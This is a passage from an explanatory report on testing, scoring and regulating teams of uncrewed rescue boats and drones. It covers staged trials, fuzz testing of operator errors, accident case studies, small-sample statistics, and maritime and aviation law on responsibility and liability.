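Riviera's *Autonomy must be fit for purpose as MASS Code is finalised* makes the case for combining simulation with trials at sea, since simulators can reproduce rare events that would be difficult or unsafe to stage. For the capsize team, the sequence might have five stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles, with software acting as the people | Conflicting rules, bad timing, rare combinations of faults | Every failure has a fix, and the test that exposed it now passes |
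| Real operators with simulated vehicles | Missed alerts, confusion about who has control, overload | Operators notice each planted fault in time to act |
| One real vehicle at a time, with floating dummies | Hardware faults, weather problems, weak radio links | The vehicle stops on command and copes with a lost link, at full working distance and in the roughest sea it may face |
| All the vehicles together, with dummies | Incompatible messages, blocked airspace, gaps in handovers | The team can still finish after losing any one vehicle |
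| Full exercise with the lifeboat crew, a helicopter and the mission coordinator | Crowded radio channels, competing orders, trouble getting people aboard | No near miss remains unexplained, and the service has listed the conditions it hasn't tested |

The Plymouth Sound trials, where most of the vehicles couldn't carry out their joint mission, show why even a team in a hurry shouldn't skip the fourth stage. After any serious failure, the team should also go back a stage or two, so that engineers can reproduce the fault in simulation and check the repair before anyone returns to the water.

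A full exercise has to continue after a drone spots the casualty, through recovery and transport. In February 2025, a team tested uncrewed boats and aircraft off St. Thomas in the Caribbean, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Research and Development Center evaluates unmanned search and rescue capabilities*. The tasks included recovering a person from the water, and the people in command were in several places. In an exercise described in the U.S. Coast Guard's *U.S., Canadian, and Japanese Coast Guards complete joint search and rescue exercise* (2026), crews had to locate, recover and transport mock casualties.

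### Looking for mistakes by the thousand

*HIFuzz* applies fuzz testing, which tries large numbers of unusual inputs, to human actions such as setting the throttle wrongly or switching modes at a bad moment. On a test flight in spring 2023, one of the research group's drones crossed its programmed boundary and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot had left the throttle slightly too high, hadn't set what the drone should do at the boundary, and reacted late.

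The method has three levels. At level 1, software takes the pilot's place and sends commands to a simulated drone. At level 2, a person commands a simulated drone with a real handheld controller, following instructions from a phone app on what to do and when. Level 3 uses a real drone outdoors. Between levels 1 and 2, testers group similar results and choose a few tests from each group. Before level 3, they analyse the hazards, fix the faults and repeat the level 2 tests.

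The researchers ran 700 simulated tests, out of roughly 160,000 possible combinations, and repeated 29 of them with people. Four reviewers judged 19 of those 29 problematic, but had to discuss 12 of the cases before they agreed. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, as it should, and another flew home. In the third, the autonomous software and the pilot competed for control until the simulated drone crashed.

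A simulated pilot follows a script, so it can show that a wrong throttle position is dangerous but not why people set it wrong. In field tests, real pilots almost always remembered to move the throttle to neutral during take-off, but they often left it slightly out of neutral because they were supervising several drones at once. A reminder wouldn't have helped much, so the researchers changed the take-off routine to let the throttle stay in neutral throughout.

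Level 2 tests have limits too. Two members of the research team carried them out, and because the app prompted each action, the tests couldn't show whether an operator would notice trouble unaided. Only one test had reached level 3. Simulation can also miss faults. For several months, the group's drones had a take-off fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

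In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process and varied the timing of each action. They ran 11,160 simulated tests on a search-and-rescue drone system over 248 hours and found eight real faults. The system's developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

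One fault depended on when the pilot tried to take manual control during take-off. Within the first second, the command had no effect in any of the 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, it failed in 65 per cent of runs. After five seconds it always worked, so a tester who waited six seconds each time would have missed the fault.

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real drone, and four reappeared. One of these nearly caused a crash, and the pilot had to intervene. The two that did not reappear involved programmed boundaries, which the simulator represented poorly. They warn that fuzz testing may not find every fault. It varies only the conditions that testers specify, so a rescue service would need to add conditions such as a pitching deck or a landing place that has moved.

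### When the drone returns but the mission fails

Testing only for crashes can miss much of what goes wrong. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, experienced drone teams flew 34 missions in four days to assess the damage. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) found 51 human errors in the mission logs, with only three missions free of them. Another 27 missions delivered their data late or in poorer condition than requested, and four failed.

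The researchers classified an error as terminal if it stopped the mission from producing usable data, and non-terminal if it only delayed or degraded the result. They also classified errors by activity. Thirty-five were procedure-based, such as skipping a check or mislabelling files, and 16 were skill-based, meaning they involved configuring or controlling the drone. The researchers couldn't separate slips from deliberate violations because the logs didn't record what people had intended.

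None of the errors directly caused the loss of an aircraft, because almost all of them concerned settings or data. Thirteen happened before take-off, three in flight and 35 after landing. On three of the four failed missions, a software bug pointed the camera in the wrong direction. The drones flew the right routes and took pictures at the right intervals, but the pictures were useless. The pilots could have seen the problem on their screens. On the fourth mission, the squad forgot to start recording and didn't notice during the check after landing.

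All four flights could have passed a flight safety review. In the capsize, the fixed-wing drone could have the same camera fault and return undamaged without having properly searched any of zone A. Flight safety and mission success therefore need separate scores. A search trial should end only when the coordinator has usable results and has updated the map correctly.

The count of 51 is a minimum, because the people who managed the data noticed most of the errors when files arrived incomplete or in the wrong format. A pilot's mistake that left no trace in the data probably went unrecorded, so the low number of in-flight errors is weak evidence that the flying went well. Training alone may not solve the problem, since every squad had trained or deployed within the past year and received written reminders of the required format. Software that names the files automatically and warns the pilot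 when the camera isn't recording seems a better remedy.

### Cutting the engine of a drone that was climbing

Operators can also lose a working aircraft because they misunderstand what it is doing. In June 2018, a British Army surveillance drone called a Watchkeeper was landing at West Wales Airport in a crosswind. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues at the University of Southampton reconstructed the accident that followed, using the official inquiry and discussions with four specialists.

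The drone touched down, but its automatic landing system didn't sense the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The crew missed the alert, which was hard to see on the display. In the video they were watching, the grass below seemed to be standing still, so they concluded that the drone had landed beside the runway. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the pilot tried to abort the landing manually, and two seconds later cut the engine. The drone fell from 40 feet (12 metres), glided across a road and hit a tree. The crash was near a school, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019).

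Lynch and colleagues used a model in which people's expectations guide their actions, and what they then see changes their expectations. They compared a version of the crew's decisions with a version of what should have happened. The main difference was that the pilots should have been checking the display that showed the landing stages.

The crew's mistake was understandable. Drones had drifted off the centre line at this airport before, and air traffic control had reported a touchdown. The crew also knew that a Watchkeeper slows quickly on grass, so they thought they had to cut the engine fast. Five people were in a cabin that normally held three. When someone behind the pilots said "engine cut", the pilots couldn't tell who it was. It was also unclear on this training flight whether the pilot or the instructor had the final say.

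Lynch and colleagues recommend giving operators of uncrewed ships alerts they can hear as well as see, clear roles, carefully used video and more practice with abnormal events. Boats usually give people more time than aircraft do, but they also respond more slowly. In the capsize, software might already be backing the surface vehicle away from a swimmer when the operator sees the swimmer close to the camera and cuts the engine. The vehicle could then drift into the swimmer. A service can stage this safely in a simulator without warning the operator.

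The reconstruction relies on the inquiry's account, and hindsight makes the missed alert look more obvious than it was. But the case for better simulation has other support. Janes reports that Richard Felton, a former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority, criticised the manufacturer and the defence ministry for "not making the most of simulation", in connection with inquiries into two Watchkeeper crashes in 2017.

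### How to score a team

A service needs to choose its measures before the trials begin, or it may later pick the ones that make the team look good. Each of these can mislead if used alone:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and to recover | Minutes from the alert to a confirmed sighting, and to having the casualty aboard | The average leaves out anyone the team never found |
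| Missed casualties | Dummies that nobody found, including any that a vehicle passed over | Staff may have put the dummies where they were easy to see |
| Near misses | The closest distance between each vehicle and any person or aircraft | People report only the ones they notice |
| Interventions | Who took over, why, and whether they needed to | A low number can mean good software or an inattentive operator |
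| Quality of handovers | Seconds with nobody watching the casualty, and whether the new operator can state the vehicle's task and mode | A fast handover may leave out something important |
| Operator workload | Operators' own ratings, and their response times in the busiest five minutes | An average over two hours hides the peak |

Suppose one team finds two of four dummies in 20 minutes each and never finds the others, while another finds all four in an average of 50 minutes. The first team has the shorter average time but would have left two people in the water in a real rescue.

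Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents and can have the same causes. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* describes an uncrewed aircraft that had flown over the English Channel and then lost both engines near an airport, probably because of a data error on board. A pilot on the ground could see it and landed it without damage. The event led to changes in the hardware and software, although a count of damaged aircraft would not include it.

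Trained observers can use a checklist to assess handovers and teamwork. Lynch (2025) developed one in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that covers the machine's behaviour as well as the person's. For instance, an operator should weigh a recommendation before accepting it, and the software should recognise when the operator is overloaded and offer to take back some tasks. Two specialists reviewed the checklist, and Lynch tried it on two one-hour sessions of drone flights, so it is a good starting point but not yet a proven way to score teams.

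The service should also run the same scenarios with only its usual boats and aircraft. Without that comparison, it can't tell whether the uncrewed vehicles save time or just add work.

### What 30 clean trials can show

Suppose the team completes 30 trials without a serious failure, such as leaving a casualty unwatched. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

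(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is close to:

p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For 30 trials without a serious failure, it gives a limit of 10 per cent (the exact figure is 9.5), so the team could still fail on about one mission in ten. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 such trials, which few rescue services could run. If one of the 30 trials ended in a serious failure, the limit would rise to about 15 per cent.

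The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real missions. If only three of the 30 took place at night, only those three provide evidence about night searches. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a limit of 63 per cent. If engineers made a major change to the software after the twentieth trial, only ten trials tested the current version, and the limit for that version is 26 per cent.

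Combining separate limits creates a different problem. If each of the five uncrewed vehicles has 30 clean trials and the service assumes a 10 per cent failure rate for each, the chance that at least one fails on a mission appears to be:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

This is too pessimistic, because all five are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds in this way and proposes another formula. Counting whole missions is simpler for a rescue team, and it also includes failures in how the vehicles work together.

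Simulation alone can't find every fault, even over thousands of missions. The Notre Dame simulator would not have revealed the fault that occurred in one real take-off out of seven, however many take-offs it ran.

### Planting surprises

A rehearsed demonstration is even weaker evidence than 30 varied trials, because the vehicles are charged, the engineers are standing by, and everyone knows roughly what will happen. The staged rescue at WARA-PS in 2019 showed that vehicles could pass a task along in the expected order, but a real mission may depart from that order within minutes. Shipping Australia similarly warns that evidence from "narrow, promotional trials" during the trial period for the IMO's new code could create false confidence.

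Lynch's analysis of an uncrewed survey vessel shows that a smooth demonstration can leave out most of the operator's tasks. Only 15 per cent of the tasks belonged to normal operation, and most of those were checks; the rest arose when something went wrong. Many of the important predicted errors were failures to act, such as not taking manual control when a collision was likely.

An exercise can include surprises that the team doesn't know about beforehand. For the capsize, the organisers could prepare these and draw two at random:

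- A quadcopter's battery reading falls by half while it is watching a casualty.
- A relative phones to say that a third person was aboard.
- The surface vehicle reports a position 500 metres from where it is.
- The skipper stops answering the radio for five minutes.
- A senior manager asks for one more hour of searching beyond the weather limit, much as happened before the survey vessel in the CHIRP report capsized.

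Someone outside the design team should write some of the surprise events, because the designers tend to choose ones their system can handle. A separate safety officer needs to know all of them and be able to stop the exercise. Observers should record how long the team takes to notice each problem, whether it makes the vehicles safe before replanning, and whether everyone ends up following the same plan.

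Somebody still had to imagine these events, so success doesn't prove that the team can handle every event. But no team can practise them all. The Watchkeeper simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts, which can form 288,420 pairs. The simulator couldn't reproduce the combination that led to the 2018 crash. Varied surprises let people practise recognising that they have misunderstood the situation, which the Watchkeeper crew had only seconds to do.

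When the team fails to handle a surprise, or something unplanned goes wrong at sea, the service should turn the event into a new simulated test and vary its timing and conditions. Chambers and colleagues recommend doing this with any unexpected behaviour in the field. The service can then rerun the test after every software update, because an update may bring back an old fault.

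## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

A rescue team must operate within the law and know who is responsible if one of its vehicles injures somebody. Much maritime law dates from when every ship had a crew.

### The duty to help people in distress

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship's master who learns that people are in distress and is in a position to help must go to them with all speed. A master who can't go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to impose a similar duty on the masters of ships flying their flags, unless helping would seriously endanger the ship or the people aboard.

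Both treaties place the duty on a person. If that person is ashore, the ship may reach a casualty with nobody aboard to lower a net or pull them in. An owner could argue that such a ship is never in a position to help. If that argument were accepted, there would be one fewer potential rescuer each time an uncrewed ship replaced a crewed one. But a large ship that approaches people in the water with nobody on deck could injure them.

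In June 2025, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress and should have a plan for doing so, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025).

### The code for autonomous ships

That decision became a short chapter of the safety code for autonomous ships, which the committee adopted in May 2026. Under IMO's text, the master should comply with the SOLAS duty, and the ship and its remote operations centre (where people monitor or control it) should have a plan specific to that ship. Survivors should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew. Once aboard, they should have a way to talk to the remote operations centre, and safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety.

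The chapter sets no number of survivors, sea state or time limit, and it doesn't include a test for recovering someone unconscious.

Every ship under the code should have a human master, who may be aboard or at a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master should also have the means to intervene.

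Under one provision of the code, the master should be physically aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this means an uncrewed ship would depart from the code as soon as it picked up a survivor. This is probably an oversight, because the search and rescue chapter is clearly written for cases where survivors are aboard and the people in charge are ashore. Governments could correct it before the code becomes binding.

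A remote operations centre should have a separate certificate and minimum staffing document for each ship it operates. Its operators should at least meet the international qualification requirements for seafarers and have extra training in remote work. Adding a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the centre's approval, a sensible precaution because extra vehicles can quickly overload an operator.

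According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. The committee's December session is due to restart a working group, which will plan how to gather experience with the code. Work on a binding version should begin in 2028, and that version should be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. The road map includes a check on whether the binding code is mature enough, after which the committee could change the date it enters into force.

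### What this means for a small rescue boat

The code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS. A 7-metre rescue boat would be too small to qualify, even though SOLAS counts any ship that isn't a passenger ship as a cargo ship. The chapter generally applies from 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, and a boat that size would measure only a few. The code also excludes ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service, which covers most coastguard boats.

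A national authority might ask a charity to follow parts of the code when operating its boat, because the IMO invites governments to apply the code "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage. The SOLAS duty to assist has no minimum ship size, although it too exempts government ships on non-commercial service.

The surface vehicle in the capsize therefore needs no certificate under the code, and the code doesn't oblige it to carry survivors. National law and the collision rules still apply. A rescue service could usefully adopt the code's rescue plan, its equipment that works without a crew and its rule of one master at a time. For example, it could put the operator ashore in command of the surface vehicle until the lifeboat's crew take control with their handset, and the lifeboat's skipper in command after that.

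### Collision rules without a crew

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea apply to every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. They contain no exemption for uncrewed boats. They also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means, so as to judge the risk of collision.

The collision regulations don't explicitly require the lookout to be on board. On a generous reading, an operator with good cameras, microphones and radar can keep a lookout from shore. A stricter reading requires a lookout to understand what is happening, so a detector that draws boxes around boats isn't enough by itself. The IMO code requires ships to follow the collision regulations and gives autonomous ships no privileges over others, but it doesn't specify how sharp a camera's image must be to count as sight.

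For the capsize, the service should write down who or what keeps lookout for the surface vehicle. An operator studying sonar images from the underwater vehicle is not keeping a lookout. If spray covers the camera, the surface vehicle should slow down, because the regulations also require a safe speed for the visibility. Without a microphone, the vehicle can't pick up a fog signal or a shout.

A lost link doesn't necessarily change who must give way. Under the regulations, a vessel is "not under command" if an exceptional circumstance stops it from manoeuvring as required. It shows two red lights, one above the other, and most other vessels must keep clear of it. An uncrewed boat with a dead engine qualifies, but one that has lost contact with its operator and can still steer around traffic arguably doesn't, so it should keep giving way.

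The steering rules also cover only encounters between vessels, so they don't apply to swimmers. The regulations require the ordinary precautions of good seamanship but set no minimum distance from a person in the water. A boat could follow every steering rule and still hit someone, so the service needs its own 30-metre limit.

### Telling the port first

Other people can plan around an uncrewed boat only if they know it is there. *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (Marine Technology News, 1 July 2026) reports that the U.S. Coast Guard found several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports that had not been coordinated beforehand with the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for safety there. The Coast Guard warned that such operations could amount to a hazardous condition.

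The Coast Guard strongly recommends that operators of uncrewed vessels notify the Captain of the Port as early as practicable, contact the nearest command centre and supply the details listed in its guidance.

A rescue team can't give a week's notice of a capsize, so it can agree a standing plan with the port and then make one call at launch. The plan would cover what the vehicles look like, which radio channels they use and what they do if they lose their control link. It would also help during exercises, when the team has time to give notice but other vessels have less reason to expect a rescue.

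### Flying drones beyond sight

American rules for small drones assume that somebody is watching the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars a person from piloting more than one at a time, or acting as visual observer for more than one. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as saying that operating several aircraft would split the crew's concentration and raise the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft. The FAA can waive this rule, but without a waiver, one operator flying both quadcopters at once in the capsize would break it.

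FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes another route for public safety organisations, a faster waiver that can include flights beyond the pilot's sight and over people. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agencies have received clearance this way since April 2025. Agencies can apply for "shielded" flights up to 200 feet (61 metres), or for flights up to 400 feet (122 metres) with equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft.

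Shielding normally means staying close to buildings or other obstacles that crewed aircraft avoid. Open water has few of these, so a coastal service may need the second option. It should also check that its permission covers one pilot flying several drones, since permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight doesn't automatically cover this.

According to Alaska's transportation department, a non-federal government operator must own its drone or lease it exclusively for more than 90 days, and it can't accept payment for the flight. A drone lent by a fishing company during a search would probably not qualify. The FAA has an expedited emergency process that can cover search and rescue, but a rescue service should learn how to use it before an emergency.

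A broader rule for routine flights beyond sight is close. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December. Until it takes effect, services need the existing permissions. The August 2025 proposal, summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, includes public safety among its "civic interest" flights and would have the FAA judge plans for flying several drones case by case. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the limits for a civic-interest permit as 110 pounds (50 kilograms) per drone and 25 active aircraft, with a government contract required. The 25-aircraft limit applies to the whole organisation and does not set how many drones one person may supervise.

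Two parts of the proposal could cause problems at sea. Drones would have to take off from designated sites with controlled access, and it is unclear whether a moving lifeboat would count. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would also have to give way to drones in some circumstances, although their pilots may be unable to see a small drone. In January 2026, the FAA asked for more comments on this right-of-way question in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Whatever the final rule requires, a rescue team should keep clearing its drones from the helicopter's airspace.

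The European Union's 2019 drone regulation generally requires an authorisation, based on a risk assessment, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and normally also for one pilot flying several drones. However, the EU's 2018 aviation safety law excludes search and rescue, firefighting and coastguard flights that a public authority carries out or commissions, unless a member state chooses to apply the EU rules to them. Much of what a European rescue service may do therefore depends on national rules, and a team that crosses a border during a search may need permission from both countries.

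### When the surface vehicle hits a swimmer

Permission to operate doesn't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a quadcopter finds a swimmer near the capsized boat, with its camera pointing 20 degrees below the horizontal. A recent software update has changed the level from which the drone measures its height, so the software puts it 22 metres too high. The reported position is too far from the drone by:

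22 / tan 20° = 60 metres

The surface vehicle approaches from the same side as the drone. The planning software proposes a route that ends 50 metres short of the reported position, but that stopping point is 10 metres past the swimmer. The operator sees a clear picture of a person and a route that looks sensible on the chart. With two other requests waiting, the operator approves the route after six seconds. The vehicle's detector is meant to stop the propeller when someone is 40 metres away, but glare hides the swimmer's head and the hull hits the swimmer.

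| Party | What they controlled | What they could not control | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission coordinator | The search area and priorities, and whether to use the vehicle near people | The route and the drone's height error | Search plan, orders, radio and phone recordings |
| Operator | Whether to approve, question or reject the route | An error that the screen didn't show, and the number of vehicles assigned | Screen recording, times of requests and answers |
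| Rescue agency | Staffing, training, speed limits, and whether to retest after the update | Mistakes inside the supplier's code | Rosters, exercise results, decision to install the update |
| Vehicle manufacturer | The close-range detector and the propeller cut-off | The position sent by the drone | Camera video, engine log, results of tests in glare |
| Software supplier | The height calculation, the route planner and what the screen showed | How busy the operator was, and whether the agency retested | Version history, known faults, warnings sent with the update |

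The records could change the verdict considerably. If the supplier warned customers to recalibrate their drones and the agency ignored the warning, most of the blame shifts to the agency. If the screen showed a large circle of uncertainty around the position, the operator had a reason to question the route. If the manufacturer knew that its detector failed in glare and sold it as a safeguard anyway, it may have been reasonable for the agency to rely on it.

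Legal liability depends on the country and the contracts, and several parties may share it. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. This makes it harder for a software supplier to argue that only the boat's maker can be liable for a defect.

Under the IMO code, a ship's data should allow investigators to reconstruct its operation, including remote control and automated decisions. The minimum storage period is 30 days, so the agency should lock the records immediately after an injury. The FAA fact sheet lists the route, altitude and assigned staff among the proposed flight records, but not the pictures or what the operator saw. A rescue service would have to add these and synchronise all device clocks. If the drone's clock were 20 seconds wrong, investigators couldn't tell whether the operator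 had approved a fresh picture or an old one. At 3 metres per second, the surface vehicle travels 60 metres in that time.

### Responsibility without control

After the collision, it would be easy to blame the operator, whose name is on the approval. The operator also had a stop button. But suppose the swimmer first became visible in the vehicle's camera at 15 metres. At 3 metres per second, that left five seconds to notice, understand and act, and the early experiments on inland vessels suggested that taking over needs more than 20. To give the operator 20 seconds from that distance, the vehicle would have had to travel at:

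15 / 20 = 0.75 metres per second

The agency had more control over this collision than the operator with the button, because it set the speed limit and decided how many vehicles the operator supervised and whether anyone tested the update.

The code has the same difficulty. Its operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the task. They should also have ample time and sufficient information. Without those, the first requirement only serves to assign blame. If good operators regularly miss a false position planted in exercises, the agency has to change the speed, the display or the staffing before it can fairly hold an operator responsible.

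Naming a responsible person is still worthwhile, because unclear authority can keep a vessel out too long, as in the CHIRP report. But that person needs authority before the emergency as well as during it. In the capsize, the operator should be able to refuse a third vehicle, and someone at the agency should be able to keep the surface vehicle in harbour until the team has tested the new software.
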